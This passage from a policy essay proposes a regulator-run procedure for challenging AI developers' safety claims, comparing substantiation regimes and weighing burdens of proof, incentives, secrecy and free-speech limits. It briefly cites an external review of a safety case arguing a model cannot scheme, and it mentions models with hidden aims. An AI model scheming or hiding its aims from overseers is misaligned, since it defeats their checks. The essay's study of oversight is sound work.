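| Regime | Who can challenge | What starts it | Deadline | Evidence needed | Who produces and who persuades | If the company fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC demand | FTC | Decision to investigate | Set in each demand | Reasonable basis held before the claim | Company produces, FTC persuades | Order to stop the claim |
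| Australian substantiation notice | ACCC or ASIC | Any promotional claim | 21 days | Anything capable of supporting the claim | Company produces, regulator persuades | Fine for silence, possibly a public warning |
| California section 17508 | Listed state and local officials | Written demand | "Reasonable time" | Adequate proof of the facts | Company produces, official persuades | Court order or public warning |
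| National Advertising Division (NAD) | Companies, non-governmental organisations, NAD itself | Filed challenge | NAD's timetable | Support for the claim | Advertiser does both | Recommendation, then referral to an agency |
| FDA review of older drugs | FDA | Notice after an expert panel's rating | Two years at first | Well-controlled studies | Maker does both | Loss of approval |
| EPA special review | EPA | Product meets a risk criterion | None that held in practice | Proof that exposure is harmless or the study is invalid | EPA presents first, maker persuades | Restriction or cancellation |
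| EPA data call-in | EPA | Missing studies | 90 days to show a start, then a date for each study | The studies ordered | Maker produces | Suspension of sales |
| SEC marketing rule | SEC | Examination or other demand | On demand | Good grounds to expect to support the claim | Adviser produces, SEC persuades | Presumed violation, then a penalty |
| California's SB 53 | Attorney general | Lawsuit | None | Truth, or good faith and reasonableness | State does both, except perhaps on good faith | Up to $1 million |
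| EU AI Act request | European Commission | Need to assess compliance | Set in each request | Correct and complete answer | Developer produces, Commission persuades | Possible fine |
| EU product liability | Injured person | Plausible claim in court | Set by the court | Relevant evidence | Company produces on order, claimant persuades with help from presumptions | Presumed defect |

None of these regimes allows an outsider to trigger a compulsory demand with a fixed deadline and a penalty for weak evidence. NAD accepts challenges from outsiders but relies on other bodies for enforcement. When ASO, which claimed its bandages healed wounds "2x faster", did not follow NAD's recommendations, NAD could only refer the matter to the FTC and the FDA, according to JD Supra's *Advertising Law Compliance in 2026*.

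### The nearest proposals

No bill or paper appears to propose a procedure for challenging AI developers' claims one at a time. The design below combines elements of the regimes in the table and some recent proposals about AI.

The bill closest to a challenge procedure is probably Representative Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the House. It would require frontier developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk for each new model, in a machine-readable format that makes claims easier to verify. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks, and very large ones would also need a licensed outside body to judge whether their precautions are adequate. Members of the public could report serious incidents, but the bill's transparency provisions don't let them demand the evidence for a particular claim. The bill also prohibits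 only "knowingly" inaccurate statements in developers' reports, so a developer might not violate it by publishing a false claim it never checked.

Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for judges deciding how much access to AI evidence a party in a lawsuit should get. The judge first asks whether the party needs more access and whether it would help. If the party couldn't prove their case even with everything the developer has, the judge denies further access.

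This first step would stop a challenger who wanted to prove that the invented developer's model helps novices, because the developer's study of twelve people can't prove that either. If she only had to prove that the developer lacked adequate evidence, she could do so by pointing to the study. A challenge procedure should therefore test the developer's evidence and leave open whether the claim is true.

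### From petition to finding

Anyone could file a petition with the regulator, which alone could demand evidence. The petition would quote one sentence, name the model version and give a specific reason for doubt. In the invented case, a biologist quotes the claim that the model "gives novices no meaningful help towards a weapon" and attaches the virologist's memo. A gap in the developer's document, such as a study reported without the number of participants, could also be reason enough.

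The law would have to define which claims people can challenge. Vishwarupe and colleagues have a rule for conference papers that could work here. It covers any claim used to argue that a model is ready for release, that it is above or below a danger threshold, or that its safeguards are adequate. It does not cover a test score reported on its own.

Petitioners also need to be able to gather evidence without a developer banning or suing them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a legal safe harbour. A challenge law could protect people who test in good faith, provided they send any hazardous answers only to the regulator.

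The regulator would have 15 working days to screen the petition. It would check that the challenged sentence makes a factual claim and that the petition gives a specific reason to doubt it. It would combine petitions about the same claim and would have to explain any refusal in writing. It could also start a challenge itself.

If the petition passed, the regulator would send a notice that quotes the sentence and lists the reasonable ways to read it. The developer would have to preserve the model version and its test records, and send all evidence for and against the claim within ten working days. The FTC gave Workado the same deadline for its records.

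The reply would have two dated parts, one for evidence the developer held when it made the claim and one for later evidence. The invented developer would put the study's protocol, recruitment records and results in the first part. If it has since tested 300 people, that study would go in the second part, where it could support a new claim but not the original one. A reply to a challenge to the 99% blocking rate would list every test run, including abandoned ones.

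Three experts with no recent contracts with AI developers would then have 30 working days to read the evidence in confidence. They would judge whether it existed when the developer made the claim and whether it supports the claim on each reasonable reading. They should also consider who produced the evidence. Cen and colleagues report that in the New Jersey case about the DNA program TrueAllele, the program's creator had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies that supposedly validated it. The petitioner would get a summary of the evidence without the hazardous details and could respond once.

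The regulator would then publish a finding that the claim stands, that the developer must narrow it, or that the developer must withdraw it. Narrowing would probably be common, because companies often test a narrow task and then make a sweeping claim, as Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* points out. The hypothetical developer could keep a claim limited to what its study of twelve novices found. It would have to stop using the original sentence immediately, even if it appealed, and notify the customers and governments that had received it. A developer with no study would have to withdraw the claim.

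The whole process would take about eleven weeks. A finding would cover only the version named in the notice. To decide when a modified model counts as a new one, the regulator could use the criteria for "substantial" modifications that the House of Representatives bill would require the Commerce Department to write.

A developer could correct a claim at any stage. It should receive a lower penalty if it found the mistake itself, disclosed it promptly and fixed it. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar safe harbour for companies that uncover violations through audits. But if the developer had used the claim to justify a release, the review should continue even after the claim is withdrawn, so that the developer can't avoid an embarrassing finding by deleting the claim.

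### Where the burdens should fall

The petitioner would start with a light burden of production, which the virologist's memo would satisfy. The notice would then shift the burden to the developer. If the developer sent nothing, it would lose by default and have to withdraw the claim.

The regulator should normally keep the burden of persuasion. If the dispute is over whether the developer had adequate evidence, the regulator can usually meet this burden with the developer's own file, as the FTC can. The burden would matter more in a dispute over whether the model really helps novices.

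Moving the burden of persuasion to the developer is defensible because the developer chose the claim's wording, could have run a better study, and would have to give up only a sentence if it failed. But tests can rarely establish that something is absent, such as a dangerous capability, so a developer would lose many cases over such claims even when its model was harmless.

Shifting the burden of proof to the developer seems justified when the developer has destroyed the relevant records. It also seems justified when the developer relies on the claim to release a model that has crossed the developer's own warning line, because the public then bears the risk if the claim is wrong. After *Greenwich Collieries*, an American legislature would have to provide for either exception explicitly.

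### The incentives to make an unsupported claim

A developer might still gamble on a weak claim if the likely profit exceeded the likely penalty. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar gamble, a company's decision whether to put a model on the market. The company knows how its model behaves, but the regulator sees only test results. The company pays an entry fee, C, and chooses a "licence" that sets how much it can earn for each possible test result, up to a cap, R.

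The regulator wants companies with bad models to stay out and companies with good ones to enter. If E is the average amount a company can expect to earn, this requires:

- for every non-compliant model and every licence, E ≤ C
- for every compliant model and at least one licence, E > C

Suppose the fee is $5 million and a licence pays $100 million if the safeguards block 299 hazardous requests in a row, and nothing otherwise. Safeguards with a 1% failure rate have a 4.95% chance of passing, so the expected payout is $4.95 million, which is less than the fee, and the company stays out. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance of passing is about 74%, so entering is clearly worthwhile. The company bears the burden of proof because its model counts as non-compliant unless the results show otherwise.

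The usual 5% error rate works here only because the fee is 5% of the potential earnings. If the fee were $1 million and the market were worth $10 billion, a bad model's chance of passing would have to be no higher than 1 in 10,000. The safeguards would then have to block 917 requests in a row to pass.

Each model produces test results with certain probabilities, which the paper calls its evidence distribution. The paper's main theorem is that a regulator can use such a scheme to keep out every non-compliant company and attract every compliant one if and only if the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, such as a failure rate of exactly 1%. "Convex" means that any random mixture of two non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant.

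Convexity matters because a mixture's expected earnings are the average of what its parts would earn, so if neither part can make a profit, the mixture can't either. A regulator who classed a mixture of two bad parts as compliant could therefore attract it only by also making one of those parts profitable.

Mixing two failure rates of at least 1% can't produce one below 1%, so a rule that the overall rate must be below 1% meets the condition, but a rule that sets this limit separately for biology and cybersecurity doesn't. Suppose one model fails on 1.5% of biology requests and no cybersecurity requests, and another does the reverse. Both models break the second rule, but a company that sends each request to one of them at random fails on only 0.75% of requests in each field, so it complies without improving either model.

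Singh and colleagues simulated a company that mixed three prohibited distributions in this way. The company got past a regulator that tested for each distribution separately, but not a regulator that tested for all their mixtures. But banning all the mixtures also excludes some compliant companies, and a regulator that averages results across fields could overlook a weak field. This is a modest argument for challenging claims one at a time, because a rule about a single average is more likely than a checklist to meet the theorem's condition.

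The model assumes that companies try to maximise their expected profit, and it predicts only their decision before the test. A reckless company might enter anyway, and a bad model might still pass. A regulator that chose the wrong measure would make weak standards look legitimate. The theorem also can't address hidden aims, because it relies on test results alone.

The theorem is about entering a market, but similar arithmetic applies to challenges. Suppose an unsupported claim has a 5% chance of surviving review and would bring in $50 million in sales, all of which the developer would lose if the claim failed. The developer gains on average unless the penalty is above about $2.6 million. SB 53's maximum of $1 million is too low to deter the developer. The House of Representatives bill has the same maximum but counts each day as a new violation, so three days of violations would be enough.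 If most claims never faced a challenge, the penalty would have to be higher.

### Companies might say less

A challenge procedure would give developers another reason to keep quiet, and many already disclose little. In the 2025 transparency index cited by Vishwarupe and colleagues, the average score was nine points lower than a year earlier, and six major developers, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models.

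A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary of the law, raised the same problem, arguing that a ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The summary's author replied that the law also requires companies to publish their risk assessments. The commenter pointed out that this requirement doesn't cover interviews and blog posts, where companies could still say less.

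The author's reply is the best answer to the objection, but only if the law specifies what companies must disclose. American states are converging on requiring companies to publish safety frameworks, with similar bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Ball (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, drafted a federal version that would also make developers describe how far outsiders can reproduce their results. But the advocacy group ARI warns in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that under SB 53, a company could in effect write that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant.

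A better law would require each developer to answer set questions, such as how much its model raised novices' success at a defined task, how many people it tested, and what the margin of error was. "We have not tested this" would be an acceptable answer, and a useful one for customers and officials. To protect informal discussion, the law could exempt claims made in interviews and blog posts unless the developer repeated them in official or sales documents.

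### Rivals and campaigners might flood the process

The court in *King Bio* worried about harassment, and AI disputes can produce requests on a much larger scale. Cen and colleagues describe how news publishers suing OpenAI spent more than 150 hours searching its training data on computers it provided. A mistake then erased the results from one of the computers, and each side blamed the other. The publishers then sent OpenAI formal requests, nearly 500 million by OpenAI's count. Even a request that large may come from a real need for evidence that only the other side has.

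Under the proposed design, a petitioner could challenge only one sentence at a time and would never see the developer's file, so a rival would gain little commercial information. The regulator could also limit open challenges against one model, for example to five, and take the most serious first.

With that much discretion, the regulator could also ignore petitions it found inconvenient. The House of Representatives bill has this weakness in how it handles incident reports, because officials must review reports from developers but "may" review reports from the public. If the regulator had to publish its reasons and meet a firm deadline, outsiders could at least see when it had refused to act.

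### Answers might expose secrets or hazards

Confidential review answers most of this objection. The developer's evidence could stay on its premises, and the House of Representatives bill would let companies restrict auditors' note-taking and copying. But the public would have to trust the experts without seeing the evidence, and a reviewer could still memorize secrets.

In the second part of the test by Cen and colleagues, a judge decides what a developer must reveal by comparing the benefit of the requested access with the risk to the developer. The ratio of benefit to risk must be at least as high as it is for the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the legal claim. In an invented example, the minimum access is worth $500,000 to the challenger and carries an expected loss of $1 million for the developer, a ratio of 0.5. A study file worth $300,000, with an expected loss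 of $50,000, has a ratio of 6 and passes. Model weights worth $100 million, with an expected loss of $10 billion, have a ratio of 0.01 and fail. Both sides would argue over these numbers, but they would have to explain their estimates, and the developer could not rely only on a claim of confidentiality.

In the third part, the developer can offer safer evidence that would prove the same thing, or accept an adverse inference, meaning that the court assumes the missing evidence would have hurt its case. In a challenge, the equivalent of accepting an adverse inference is withdrawing the claim. A developer that considers its biology data too dangerous to show even three vetted experts could therefore keep the data secret if it stopped making the claim.

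### Regulators might lack expertise, and small developers might suffer

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* shows how much work a careful review takes. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, which is about four months of full-time work for one person. They had little contact with Google DeepMind but still found important problems. For example, DeepMind had argued that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. The reviewers answered that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024 without any stealth.

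At that rate, twelve full-time reviewers could handle about 36 challenges a year, and most single claims should take less time than a whole safety case. Hiring the reviewers may be harder than paying them. An early version of SB 53 delayed mandatory audits so that the new auditing industry could grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. A regulator could start with claims that statisticians and biologists can already judge, and leave disputes about whether a model has hidden aims until better methods exist.

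Small developers would find it harder to pay for large studies, and Singh and colleagues warn that shifting the burden of proof could strengthen established companies. Ball would require a published safety framework only from companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in three years. The House of Representatives bill sets the same minimum for "large" developers and adds a revenue test of $50 million. A challenge law could use a similar threshold for its set questions but still let people challenge claims that smaller companies choose to make. A small company could then avoid the cost by claiming only what it had tested.

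### American speech law

The US Constitution limits the government's power both to suppress statements and to compel them. Under *Pearson v. Shalala*, a 1999 federal appeals decision, the FDA could not ban health claims for supplements just because scientists had not reached significant agreement on them. It first had to consider whether a disclaimer would prevent the claims from misleading people. The court did not rule out a ban where the evidence against a claim outweighed the evidence for it. An AI regulator should therefore consider having a developer narrow a claim before ordering the developer to withdraw it.

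*X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 decision by another federal appeals court, is a bigger obstacle to requiring developers to make claims. California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional because it forced the companies to express views on contested subjects. Requiring a developer to report how many novices took part in a study, and how they did, seems much safer legally, because courts are more tolerant of laws that make companies disclose facts about their own products. Requiring it to declare whether a model's risks are acceptable would be closer to the California law.

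The regulator can avoid part of the problem by collecting evidence in confidence and publishing its findings in its own words. The company could then choose how to narrow its claim and would not have to print an official disclaimer. EFF and its co-signatories argue that the disclaimers in the FTC's proposed policy on AI accuracy make the policy's constitutional problems worse.

Moving the burden of persuasion to the developer could also discourage lawful speech. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required veterans seeking a tax exemption to prove they did not advocate overthrowing the government. The Court feared that people who had to prove their speech was lawful would avoid even lawful speech. Advertising gets less First Amendment protection, and misleading advertising gets none, but a court might treat a system card as scientific speech,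 which gets more. The procedure would therefore be easiest to defend for claims in sales material.

### Choices that solve one problem and worsen another

Several features that answer one objection strengthen another:

| Design choice | What it helps with | What it makes worse |
|---|---|---|
| Set questions that every large developer must answer | Silence | Free-speech objections |
| Petitions from anyone | Officials who don't look for weak claims | The volume of requests |
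| Confidential replies | Trade secrets and hazards | Public trust in the findings |
| Burden of persuasion on the developer | Cases where the evidence is evenly balanced | Silence and free-speech objections |
| Narrowing before withdrawal | Free-speech objections | Deterrence, since an overstatement costs less |
| Size threshold for the set questions | Costs to small developers | Gaps in what is known about smaller companies' models |
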